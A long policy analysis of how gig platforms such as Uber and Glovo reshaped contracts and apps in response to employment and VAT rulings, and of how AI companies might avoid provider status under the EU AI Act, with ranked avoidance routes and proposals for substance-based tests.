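In March 2021, less than a month after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Uber announced that it would treat all of its more than 70,000 British drivers as workers. They now get a pension and holiday pay. The holiday pay is 12.07% of earnings, according to City AM's *Uber drivers plot exodus as platform swerves ‘taxi tax’*. This matches the statutory 5.6 weeks of paid leave, which is 12.07% of the remaining 46.4 weeks in the year.

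However, Uber did not adopt the part of the judgment that covered the time drivers spend waiting for a trip. According to TaxiPoint's *Agent model brings Uber operations in line*, Uber guarantees the minimum wage only for "engaged time". That time starts when a driver accepts a trip. If a driver is logged on for eight hours and spends five of them on trips, the guarantee covers five.

### From agent to principal

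Uber's contracts with passengers stayed the same for another year. It still took bookings as the driver's agent, so on paper the driver supplied the ride. This changed because of licensing law rather than employment law. In December 2021, the High Court ruled that a minicab operator in London must itself contract with the passenger to provide the journey, which makes it the "principal". Uber became the principal on 14 March 2022, in London and elsewhere, although the ruling covered only London.

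According to HM Treasury's *Government Response to the Consultation on VAT Treatment of Private Hire Vehicles* (2025), a platform acting as an agent charges value added tax (VAT) only on its fee, while one acting as a principal charges it on the whole fare. When the platform is an agent, the driver owes VAT on the rest of the fare only if registered for it, and most drivers earn less than the £90,000 at which registration becomes compulsory.

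After reclassification, many people expected Uber to start charging 20% VAT on its fares (Tax Policy Associates, 2023). Uber paid £615 million in 2022 to settle an earlier VAT dispute. For new trips, it used the Tour Operators' Margin Scheme, under which a travel company pays VAT only on the difference between what it charges customers and what it pays for the services it resells. HM Treasury puts the effective rate under this scheme at about 4%.

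Suppose a passenger pays £24, including any VAT, and an unregistered driver receives £18:

| Uber's role | VAT is due on | VAT | Left for Uber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | its £6 fee | £1 | £5 |
| Principal, using the margin scheme | its £6 margin | £1 | £5 |
| Principal, under the ordinary rules | the full £24 | £4 | £2 |

With the margin scheme, Uber could accept the role of principal and still pay tax as if it were an agent.

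### Uber's lawsuit against its rivals

Most of Uber's competitors outside London continued to act as agents or intermediaries. Uber went to court to argue that the law outside London also required operators to contract as principal. Bloomberg Tax's *Uber Loses at UK Supreme Court on Competitor Tax Requirement* (2025) reports that a win for Uber would have made those competitors liable for VAT on all fares. They could have tried to use the margin scheme, but the tax authority, HMRC, was already disputing Uber's use of it.

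Uber won in the High Court in 2023, lost in the Court of Appeal a year later, and lost again in the UK Supreme Court on 29 July 2025, in *D.E.L.T.A. Merseyside v Uber Britannia*. The decision depended on a provision of a 1976 law that treats every contract to hire a minicab as a contract with the operator that accepted the booking. The judges reasoned that this provision would be pointless if operators already had to contract as principals. Parliament had evidently expected several business models to continue and had made the operator liable under each.

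Uber argued that its reading protected passengers better. Under the intermediary model, nobody has promised the ride until a driver arrives, so if the operator leaves a woman waiting alone at night, she has no hire contract to enforce. The judges accepted that this argument had some substance, but they did not accept that it could create a prohibition the law did not contain.

### Back to agency outside London

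The government then closed the margin scheme to minicab operators from 2 January 2026. HMRC explained the change in *VAT Tour Operators’ Margin Scheme* (2025), a brief published on 26 November. The Treasury expected the change to raise more than £700 million a year.

Uber changed its contracts on the day the rule took effect. TaxiPoint's *PRINCIPAL TO AGENCY* (2026) describes how Uber became an agent again across England and Wales outside London, with drivers contracting directly with passengers. In London, Uber had to remain the principal and pay VAT on full fares. In its first-quarter report, Uber (2026) called the change "primarily driven by regulatory and tax considerations" and said it was "no longer responsible" for the rides in the affected markets.

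| Period | Uber's role in London | Uber's role elsewhere in England and Wales | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 2022 | Agent | Agent | – |
| March 2022 to 1 January 2026 | Principal | Principal | Licensing ruling for London |
| Since 2 January 2026 | Principal | Agent | End of the margin scheme |

Much less seems to have changed in practice. Uber told City AM that its share of fares was the same, and its UK general manager told TaxiPoint that drivers would keep their worker status. Some drivers were angry, and there were calls in private groups for a "mass log off", but Uber reported no disruption. The new contracts cut Uber's reported revenue for the quarter by $1.0 billion, mostly because that revenue no longer included payments to drivers. Operating income from its worldwide ride business rose by $442 million.

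A driver in Manchester is therefore an independent supplier to the passenger for VAT purposes, and a worker for Uber under employment law. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because the two laws apply different tests. But HM Treasury describes an agent as typically having looser control over the service than a principal, and the published changes concern who contracts with whom, not who sets the fares or rates the drivers. Uber acknowledges that HMRC could challenge its new position. HMRC might have a harder case than the drivers did, because courts give written contracts more weight in VAT disputes than in employment disputes.

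HMRC has meanwhile won its test case on the margin scheme against Bolt, a rival platform. Two tribunals had accepted Bolt's use of the scheme (UK Supreme Court case summary, 2026), but the Court of Appeal overturned their decisions on 12 June in *HMRC -v- Bolt Services UK Limited* (2026). The judges found Bolt's services "neither identical nor relevantly comparable" to those the scheme covers, according to *HMRC secures £190m VAT appeal win against Bolt* (Harris-Davison, 2026). The Supreme Court has since refused to hear Bolt's appeal (Law360, *Bolt Refused Chance To Appeal £190M VAT Ruling*).

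This is bad news for Uber, which has paid £1.4 billion in disputed VAT for March 2022 to September 2024 so that it can appeal. In its May report, published before the Bolt ruling, it counted this money as an asset because it expected to win. If it loses, it will have to bear the tax itself, since it cannot charge passengers more for past trips.

### Changes to the app in California

In January 2020, when AB5 wrote California's ABC test into statute, Uber changed its app there to give drivers more control over their work. Drivers could see the destination and an estimated fare before accepting a trip, and could turn trips down without a penalty. In some places, Uber let them set their own price as a multiple of its standard fare.

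These changes gave drivers some real freedom but did not last. In 2021, after voters exempted the platforms from AB5, Uber withdrew the pricing feature and showed destinations in advance only to drivers who accepted at least half of their recent requests. The timing suggests that Uber offered at least some of this freedom for its legal effect.

Despite the changes, the attorney general and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020, and on 10 August a judge ordered the companies to stop classifying drivers as contractors. Both threatened to suspend service in California, and Lyft announced it would do so at midnight on 20 August. An appeal court put the order on hold that day, and neither company suspended service.

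### Proposition 22

The platforms were already campaigning for an exemption. Proposition 22, a measure on California's November 2020 ballot, let app-based drivers remain independent contractors. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent about $200 million on it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and won with 59% of the vote.

In return, the companies had to provide some benefits:

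- earnings of at least 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for time spent on trips or deliveries;
- a payment per mile towards the cost of the car, initially 30 cents;
- a contribution to health insurance for drivers who average at least 15 hours a week on trips;
- insurance against accidents at work.

Drivers did not get overtime, unemployment insurance or pay for waiting time. The measure also requires a seven-eighths majority of the legislature for any amendment.

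Proposition 22 took effect in December 2020, less than a year after AB5 did, and the court lifted its order against the companies in April 2021. Uber never had to employ its Californian drivers. It does not expect the cost of the new benefits to have a material effect on its business.

A trial judge held Proposition 22 unconstitutional in 2021, but an appeal court reversed most of that decision, and California's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. By then the dispute had narrowed to whether voters could legislate on compensation for injured workers, which the state constitution gives the legislature power to do. The court held that they could. It did not decide whether Uber's drivers were independent in substance, because Proposition 22 had made that question irrelevant.

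### What AB5 did to employment

If AB5 had worked as intended, companies would have reclassified contractors as employees, so self-employment would have fallen and ordinary employment would have risen by about as much. Economists at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, tested this in a 2024 study. They used a monthly US household survey to compare the occupations AB5 covered in California with the same occupations in other states, before and after the law took effect.

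In those occupations, they found that self-employment fell by 10.5% relative to the comparison group and total employment by 4.4%. They found no sign that ordinary employment had risen to make up for the lost contracts. They took this to mean that companies often stopped hiring Californian freelancers rather than making them employees.

The main difficulty in measuring what AB5 did is that the pandemic began about ten weeks after the law took effect. Comparing states removes the part of the shock they shared, but California kept many restrictions longer, and those restrictions hit some occupations much harder than others. The legislature also exempted groups that had lobbied for exemptions and added many more in September 2020, so the occupations still covered were not a random selection. Household surveys record gig work badly, since people may not mention a side job or know whether they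 are legally employees or contractors.

The direction of the result seems plausible, but we would not rely on the exact percentages. We also can't learn much about ride-hailing from them, because Uber and Lyft kept their drivers as contractors in 2020 and then won their exemption. The law may have mostly hurt smaller clients and freelancers who could not pay for a campaign.

### Glovo's fines in Spain

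In September 2020, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a courier for the delivery company Glovo was an employee. The "Rider Law", in force since August 2021, presumes that delivery riders are employees if a platform manages them through an algorithm.

Glovo kept most of its riders self-employed and changed the app. Riders no longer had to book time slots, and they could raise or lower the fee for an order by applying a multiplier. Glovo's system still distributed orders and calculated the basic fee. Labour inspectors were not persuaded and imposed penalties of €79 million in September 2022 and €57 million in January 2023. Glovo appealed and continued to use self-employed riders.

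Spain also changed its criminal code in December 2022 so that employers can go to prison if they keep workers falsely classified as self-employed after an official order or penalty. On 2 December 2024, more than four years after the Supreme Court's ruling, Glovo's German parent company, Delivery Hero, announced that Glovo would employ its Spanish riders. Glovo's co-founder Oscar Pierre was due to appear the next day before a Barcelona judge investigating possible offences against workers' rights.

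Glovo may not have gained by waiting. Delivery Hero expected the new model to reduce Glovo's earnings by about €100 million in 2025. At that rate, Glovo would have saved about €330 million between August 2021 and the announcement, and probably less because its business was smaller at first. That is less than the roughly €450 million that Spanish authorities want from it. But appeals may reduce their claim, and Glovo also kept its prices low while competitors struggled with the law.

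### Subcontractors and departures

Uber Eats initially responded to the Rider Law by moving its Spanish deliveries to subcontractors that employed the riders. Customers still ordered through its app, but the contributions were owed by smaller companies with less money than Uber. Spanish law limits this approach, because a subcontractor that merely lends out its staff is making an illegal transfer of workers, and both companies are liable. Uber Eats brought back self-employed riders in 2022, after complaining that Glovo was gaining an advantage by not following the law.

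Deliveroo announced in July 2021, shortly before the Rider Law took effect, that it planned to leave Spain, and it stopped operating there that November. Spain accounted for less than 2% of the value of its orders, and the company said that reaching a leading position there would take too much investment. The law was probably one reason among several, since a company with a small share of a competitive market might have left anyway.

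### Patterns in the responses

These cases come from one industry, and we know about them because they led to litigation or news coverage, so companies that quietly complied are easy to miss. The takeaway platform Just Eat, for example, signed a collective agreement for its Spanish riders in 2021 and attracted much less attention than Glovo.

The best-supported pattern is that companies change the feature a legal test specifies. Uber changed its contracts when VAT depended on them and its app when control mattered, and Glovo gave riders a say over fees. This approach has worked so far for Uber's VAT outside London, where the contract matters a lot, but it failed where officials looked at the whole relationship. In Switzerland, Uber revised its model in 2023, but the social security authority decided in October 2024 that drivers were still not independent, a decision Uber has appealed.

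There is also good evidence that companies can delay for years when authorities proceed case by case. Switzerland's highest court ruled in March 2023 on drivers who had used Uber's app in 2014. New Jersey began auditing Uber's unemployment contributions in 2018, and Uber eventually paid for 2014 to 2018. The state then had to open a second audit for the following years, and Uber is contesting that audit. California's lawsuit over the period before Proposition 22 was still pending in 2026, six years after it began.

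Whether delay is profitable is less certain. At the end of March 2026, Uber had set aside $1.8 billion for all its legal, regulatory and non-income tax disputes, compared with revenue of $13.2 billion in that quarter. A company of that size can afford to keep a wrong classification for a long time. But Glovo's experience and Uber's VAT bill suggest that the final cost can exceed the saving, at least when an authority can claim the full amount for past years.

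The evidence that companies seek an exemption after losing in court is weaker. California only roughly fits this pattern, because the platforms launched their campaign in 2019, after the court decision that created the ABC test but before the state sued them. The platforms could also appeal directly to voters, which is impossible in most countries. In Britain, HM Treasury considered letting all minicab operators pay VAT as if they were agents, but rejected the idea, partly because it would have given an unjustified tax break to services that had always paid in full.

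A company that has accepted a costly role may want its rivals to have it too. Uber's lawsuit over minicab contracts and Uber Eats' complaints about Glovo both fit this pattern, though two examples from one corporate group are weak evidence. A regulator could still use this motive, since a competitor often knows more about how a business works than an inspector does.

Threats to leave are hard to interpret. Lyft planned to shut down in California, one of its largest markets, but never had to. Deliveroo did leave a country, but one it could easily do without. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company is more likely to leave a small market than a large one.

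## How companies could avoid provider status

The gig platforms mostly responded to legal tests by changing the features those tests relied on. The tests for AI providers rely on training compute, brand names, licences and corporate structure, all of which a company can change.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) classifies ways companies might avoid provider status. It covers "avoision", conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion, and includes a behaviour only if it complies with the letter of the AI Act, runs against the Act's purpose and saves the company money. It cites estimates that compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

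The taxonomy has three tiers:

- **Scope.** The company argues that the Act does not apply at all. For example, it runs its system outside the EU and has a person there turn the output into a decision about someone in Europe. It then claims that only the human decision reached the EU. A licence that excludes the EU also belongs in this tier.
- **Exemptions.** The company presents its work as scientific research or open source.
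- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties, such as a deployer or a model without systemic risk.

These predictions rest mostly on analogy, because Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act when they wrote. They point to seed producers, who responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering seeds with radiation and chemicals, and to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. These cases show that people exploit definitions, but they are much weaker evidence of which definition an AI company would exploit first or how often it would succeed.

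Eight ways to avoid provider status seem worth examining. We know of no documented case of most of them, but this is weak evidence against their use, since arrangements between affiliates leave few public traces.

### Splitting a modification

Suppose a corporate group wants to retrain an open model that was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and plans to add 120% of that compute. A single company that did this would be far above the Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. The group therefore has four affiliates train the model in turn. Each adds 30% of the original compute, just under the threshold, and passes the weights to the next.

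| Affiliate | Compute added | Total so far | Added compute as a share of the original | Added compute as a share of the version received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 1.5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 30% | 23% |
| Third | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 19% |
| Fourth | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 30% | 16% |

None of the affiliates crosses a third on either measure. The guidelines refer to the compute of "the original model" but do not specify which version that is for the second affiliate. If it is the version the affiliate received, each affiliate could add almost a third of the compute used so far. Four affiliates could then bring the model to about 3.2 times its original compute, or (4/3)^4.

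The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain no rule for adding up the compute used by several modifiers. The compute used to train inherited weights counts towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the fourth affiliate holds a model above it. But only a provider must notify the Commission, and none of the four affiliates qualifies as a provider under the one-third test.

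We don't think a corporate group could avoid provider status by splitting a modification into four runs. If the parent planned the runs and sells the result, it arguably had the whole modification developed, which would make it the provider. The one-third threshold is only an indicator, so the AI Office could also disregard it and ask whether the finished model has changed significantly. An American tax court would find the case easy under the step transaction doctrine, because the parent intended the final result from the start.

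The missing rule matters more when the four companies are unrelated. Developers on open platforms sometimes fine-tune other people's fine-tunes, although few come anywhere near 30%. If four such companies did, a court would have no common plan to find. Together they would have used more compute than the original developer, but none of them would have to document its changes. Yew and colleagues add that decentralised training can make total compute hard to measure, which might give a developer an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed a threshold.

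A fine-tuner could also avoid the one-third test by working for the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that further training by or on behalf of the original provider never creates a new model. If Basalt agrees that Fennel trains on its behalf, Fennel can use any amount of compute without becoming a provider. This seems acceptable to us if the agreement is genuine, because Basalt then has to document Fennel's work.

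### Distillation

Under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that distils a smaller "student" model from a larger "parent" may leave out the compute used to train the parent, but must count the compute used to generate the parent's outputs unless those outputs are public.

Suppose Basalt's model has 400 billion parameters. Another developer trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which were generated by Basalt's model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

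| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (50 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the parent's outputs | 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, if they stay private |
| Training the parent | – | 3 × 10^25 | No |

The student's total is 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If the parent's training counted, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

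The student's developer is still a provider because it trained a general-purpose model, and it has to document that model. It avoids only the presumption of systemic risk and the testing and security duties that follow. Slaughter and May see this as a weakness of the compute threshold, since a student can acquire many of its parent's capabilities. But counting the parent's training would be too broad, because one large model can have thousands of students and the Act would presume systemic risk in all of them, including those small enough to run on a phone.

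The outcome is less clear when Basalt distils its own model. A provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, so the AI Office might treat Basalt's small version as a stage of its large one, which already has systemic risk. But the annex would help Basalt, because it excludes the large model's training compute even if the two are the same model.

A court would probably not call distillation abusive. A student model really is smaller and cheaper to run, so it is no more artificial than a working subsidiary under *Cadbury Schweppes*. Apple's distillation from Gemini is documented, but nothing suggests that Apple chose the technique because of the AI Act.

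### Publishing synthetic data

A developer plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. However, the European Commission does not require developers to count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. If the developer puts the dataset online, its total falls to 8 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies, even though the model is the same.

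The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a company that downloads someone else's dataset and cannot know how much compute was used to produce it, but makes little sense for the company that produced it. Recital 111 of the Act also lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts. The AI Office could argue that the exclusion should not cover a developer's own data, but the guidelines do not make that distinction.

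The developer would probably have to publish more than the data it used. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Publishing only those ten might remove just a tenth of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP, leaving the total at 1.07 × 10^25.

The guidelines do not specify how long the data must stay online. A developer could upload the dataset, finish training and then delete it. That would be much like *Emsland-Stärke*, where the exported starch went straight back to Germany. A permanent release would be harder to challenge, because other people could actually use the data. But the developer's competitors could use it too, which is the main reason we expect few companies to do this.

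Some developers might not need to publish anything. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, so a report of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP is compatible with a true figure of 1.1 × 10^25. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, so a developer that knows the higher figure and reports the lower one is evading the rules, although an investigator might find this hard to prove.

### Prompts, retrieval and agent software

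Fennel could leave Basalt's weights unchanged and put its legal expertise into the software around them. Besides the searchable database of judgments, it could write detailed instructions and build an agent that drafts an answer, checks the citations and revises the draft. This work changes no parameters, so it doesn't count towards the one-third threshold, even if the product is better than a fine-tuned model would have been.

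Fennel would still be the provider of a system, with a full set of duties if the use is high-risk. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer of a high-risk system might choose prompts over fine-tuning so it can deny making a substantial modification. We doubt this argument would succeed, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification does not mention training.

Using prompts usually isn't avoidance. Companies like Willow use them because they are cheap and easy to change. Fennel would gain little legally by switching to prompts, since ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of the threshold, which is a third of the original compute. That would change if the EU lowered the threshold or adopted a test based on how the model behaves. Even then, Fennel would be choosing between two genuine ways to build a product, and *Halifax* allows businesses to choose the one with the lighter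 burden.

### A company that lends only its name

Basalt could set up a shell company to be the provider of its model, as in the earlier example of Basalt Release. The same idea is easier to carry out for high-risk systems, because there a name alone can make a company the provider:

1. Indigo launches its recruiting tool under its own name.
2. A company with no staff or assets puts its brand on the tool.
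3. The shell becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(a), and Article 25(2) releases Indigo from that role.

The shell's maximum fine could be close to zero, because small companies face the lower of the two limits. A large group's subsidiary would not qualify for the lower limit, because the EU definition of a small company that the Omnibus adopts counts linked companies together. But a subsidiary without assets couldn't pay a larger fine anyway.

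The Act's wording seems to allow this, but a court would have good grounds to look beyond it, as the UK Supreme Court did in *Hurstwood*. A court that applied the *Emeraldshaw* test would disregard a shell that has no engineers and received the role only so that Indigo could avoid the duties.

Indigo would also keep some exposure, because Article 25(2) still requires it to help the shell. A shell protects Indigo's money better than its access to the market, because Indigo also loses sales if an authority orders the shell to withdraw the tool.

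Property companies have used such shells many times when enough tax was at stake, but we know of no AI company that has used one to avoid provider status.

### Separate companies for the model and the system

Basalt could keep its model in one company and move its chatbot into another, Basalt Apps. Each company would be the provider of its own product, so the duties would remain, but until recently the split might have changed who supervised the chatbot. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office supervised a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same provider had developed both. A national authority, perhaps one that was not yet ready, would have supervised Basalt Apps instead.

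The Omnibus removed most of this advantage. The amended Article 75, in the Official Journal of the European Union, also gives the AI Office exclusive competence when the two providers belong to "the same undertaking". This has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure and the courts.

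For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can send officials to enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose periodic penalties on a company that ignores its decisions. These appear to be capped at 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day for a group with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

Companies that cooperate closely but have separate owners can still fall outside the new wording. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies under common control. Apple and Google are not one undertaking, however much of Apple's models turns out to come from Google. A group could also sell its application business to outsiders, but few would give up a successful product just to change supervisors. Dividing the system into modules would not help either, because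 the Commission's draft high-risk guidelines assess split architectures as a whole.

The Omnibus shows that the EU can treat a corporate group as one company. The Commission could likewise add up the compute that affiliates use to modify a model, but it has not done so in the guidelines.

### Leaving out the name of the base model

When a company renames someone else's open model, the provider stays the same but becomes harder for outsiders to identify. Nobody can apply the one-third test without knowing which model was the original.

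This is the best documented of the eight routes, because Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, Kimi. We have no evidence that the AI Act influenced the omission. A company that sells to American businesses has other reasons not to advertise a Chinese base model.

A company that modifies another company's model can usually keep quiet about which model it used without breaking the law. Only modifiers above the one-third threshold have to document their changes, which is hard to do without naming the original model, and this documentation doesn't have to be public. However, the Commission can fine a provider for giving the AI Office incorrect information.

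American tax law doubles the penalty for a transaction without economic substance if the taxpayer did not disclose it. The AI Act has no similar rule to make hiding a base model more expensive than naming it.

### Research and open-source labels

The Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues note that the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. They worry that companies will label their work as research and then let the results end up in products. The word "sole" should prevent the simplest version of this. A company that offers a "research preview" to European customers through an API has placed the model on the market, even if access is free.

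The open-source exemption is less valuable, because it removes only some of a provider's duties and does not cover models with systemic risk. Because the Act does not define an open-source licence, Yew and colleagues expected "open-washing", in which companies claim the exemption but withhold important parts of the model.

The European Commission narrowed this gap a few weeks after their paper appeared. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it:

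- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids users to pass the model on;
- requires a further licence above a certain number of users.

A company also loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. It may sell optional support and place proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

A model labelled "for research use only" is not open source under these rules, and it isn't exempt as research either if the company supplies it commercially. In *Gregory*, the US Supreme Court similarly did not treat the label "reorganization" as decisive.

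### What the Commission can do

The Commission's most useful power against these routes is designation. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A developer that uses distillation or publishes its data therefore has no lasting protection if its model is among the best. Companies might also try to game the capability tests that inform these decisions, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

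When the European Commission designates a model below the threshold, the designation takes effect only once the Commission informs the provider. If a model is above the threshold, the provider's duties begin when the model crosses it, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it. The developer that published its synthetic data therefore avoids these duties for the months before the decision if the AI Office accepts that the data don't count and designates the model anyway. If the AI Office rejects the exclusion, the developer has been in breach since the model crossed the threshold.

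Designation settles whether a model has systemic risk, not who its provider is, so it doesn't help against a shell company, a split modification or an unnamed base model. In these cases the Commission has to rely on its interpretation of "provider" and its power to demand information. A company that builds on a model can also lodge a formal complaint against its provider, and can tell the AI Office if it knows who really made the model. If an outside developer could identify Kimi without legal powers, the AI Office should be able to make similar discoveries.

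The Commission can also revise its guidelines without new legislation, but it needs a delegated act to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A delegated act is a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the Council can block.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, so it offers a rare view of how developers react to the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched for references to the Act in more than 4.2 million of the platform's repository cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, datasets and applications. The search covered public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. Two people then read and classified every match.

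Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. More than 1,100 of them contained short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some developers said they complied, while others assigned responsibility to their users or to the developer of the base model. Like the contracts between Basalt and Fennel, these statements do not decide who the provider is.

Only nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One developer argued that its model was not general-purpose because its training compute was below 10^23 FLOP. It described this as the Act's own threshold, but the number comes from the Commission's guidelines, where it is only an indicator. Even a developer that is right about its model may still have duties as the provider of a system.

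The most concrete reaction came from the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators. They wrote that they had retired both models to tidy up their range and to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. The law was probably one reason among several, as with Deliveroo's departure from Spain.

The study cannot show how common avoidance is. A developer that does not mention the Act may be unaware of it or deal with compliance elsewhere. Many developers probably have no provider duties, because their models are small or only lightly modified. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that others rely on the open-source exemption without meeting its conditions. They cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of the platform's models declared a machine-readable licence.

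They also covered only English text and public repositories, and a company that wanted to avoid the Act would be unlikely to say so on a public page. The nine claims seem to us better evidence of confusion than of avoidance.

### Which routes are most likely

The table ranks the routes by how likely we think companies are to use them before the end of 2028. There is almost no direct evidence, so we based the ranking on the tax and gig-economy cases and our reading of the rules.

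| Rank | Route | Cost to the company | Legal risk | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts, retrieval and agent software | Low | Low | Almost certain, but mostly for commercial reasons |
| 2 | Leaving out the base model's name | Low | Low for silence, high for a false answer | Very likely |
| 3 | Distillation | Medium | Low until the Commission designates the model | Likely |
| 4 | Research and open-source labels | Low | Medium | Likely, mainly among smaller developers |
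| 5 | Separate model and system companies | Medium | Low | Possible, but of little use within a group |
| 6 | Publishing synthetic data | High | Medium | Unlikely |
| 7 | Splitting a modification between affiliates | Medium | High if the parent planned it | Unlikely while so few modifiers come near one third |
| 8 | A company that lends only its name | Low | High | Unlikely for well-known developers |

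The top three are things a company might do even if the AI Act didn't exist, so it can give a commercial explanation and may believe it. Splitting a training run between affiliates or hiring a shell company has hardly any purpose other than avoiding provider status. Courts in the tax cases were harshest on arrangements like these, such as Gregory's six-day company. We are less confident about small, obscure companies, which have less reputation to lose and could use a shell without anyone noticing.

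Several observations would count against this ranking:

- If many developers reported compute just below 10^25 FLOP and released large synthetic datasets at about the same time, we would have underrated publication.
- If most companies that sell modified open models named the base model by 2028, second place would be wrong. This could happen if American customers demand it.
- If developers of highly capable distilled models notified the Commission without waiting for designation, we would have overrated distillation as a means of avoidance.
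- If the AI Office's first disputes about who is the provider mostly involved shells or split training runs, the bottom of the table would be wrong. A single case would not be enough, because the AI Office may simply pursue the most blatant arrangement first.

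## Designs for a test based on substance, and the case for bright lines

A test for provider status should cover only the companies that make a model riskier. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write that a criterion should ideally track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many companies. The Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers is easy to measure and covers very few companies, but it tracks risk badly. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving a finished model raised its test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

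### Compute plus a scan of consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the threshold that makes a modifier a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute. Every modifier would also carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of whom a change could harm and how, and would become a provider if the scan found a major new risk. The method comes from engineering, where teams list the ways a product might fail and rank them by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection.

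Fennel would start by listing how its legal model could fail. The model might invent a court judgment, or reveal a client's name from the contracts in the training data. Fennel would then consider whether its training had made these failures more likely or more serious than in Basalt's original model. If the training had created a major risk, Fennel would be a provider despite using a tiny fraction of Basalt's compute.

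Hacker and Holweg expect the test to give these results:

- Adding instructions, searching ordinary company documents or fine-tuning lightly on harmless data would not normally make a company a provider.
- Fine-tuning on biased or risky data would, however little compute it took.
- Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback normally would, because it changes how the model weighs competing values.
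- Removing safeguards by changing the model's parameters would.

A company that increased an ordinary risk would have only the basic duties of documentation and copyright compliance. One that affected a systemic risk would also have to meet the testing and security duties in Article 55. Hacker and Holweg also want the EU to create intermediate duties, so that a company that modifies a model is no longer treated either as a full provider or as not a provider at all. A company that made a substantial change would evaluate the risks in proportion to that change, and one that made a minor change would only analyse the consequences internally and document them.

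A scan on paper would probably have missed the result of the insecure-code experiment, because few people would have predicted it from the training data. Hacker and Holweg separately recommend comparing the original and modified models' results on the same tests. That could have revealed the problem if the tests had included questions unrelated to programming. We would make this comparison part of the scan.

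The scan also doesn't settle every case. Suppose a company connects a model to outdated maintenance manuals, and a worker could die as a result. Hacker and Holweg still would not make the company a model provider. They reason that the tests in Article 55 would not find an outdated manual, and that the company already has to compensate injured workers under ordinary liability law. The result is sensible, but the company would need to understand both laws to predict it.

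### Providers and manufacturers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for defects. Hacker and Holweg argue for a one-to-one match between the directive and the AI Act, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive.

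Suppose a company fine-tunes Basalt's model to answer questions about medicines, and a patient takes a dangerous dose. Hacker and Holweg would first put the same question to the original model. If only the fine-tuned version recommends that dose, the fine-tuner is responsible. If the original does too, Basalt is responsible, and if both companies contributed, the patient can claim from either. To make such comparisons easier, they propose a voluntary archive of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model, the law would presume that the fault was in the original until the developer showed otherwise.

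The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It does not cover discrimination, so an applicant whom Indigo's tool wrongly rejected would have to rely on national law.

Using the same concept in both laws would save companies from making two separate legal arguments about one modification. But it would also make provider status more expensive, which would give companies more reason to avoid it. If the Commission kept the one-third threshold, the patient's claim against the fine-tuner could depend on a ratio of training compute that has nothing to do with the injury. The legal basis is also uncertain for models, because the AI Act defines a substantial modification by comparison with a high-risk system's conformity assessment, and general-purpose models don't have one.

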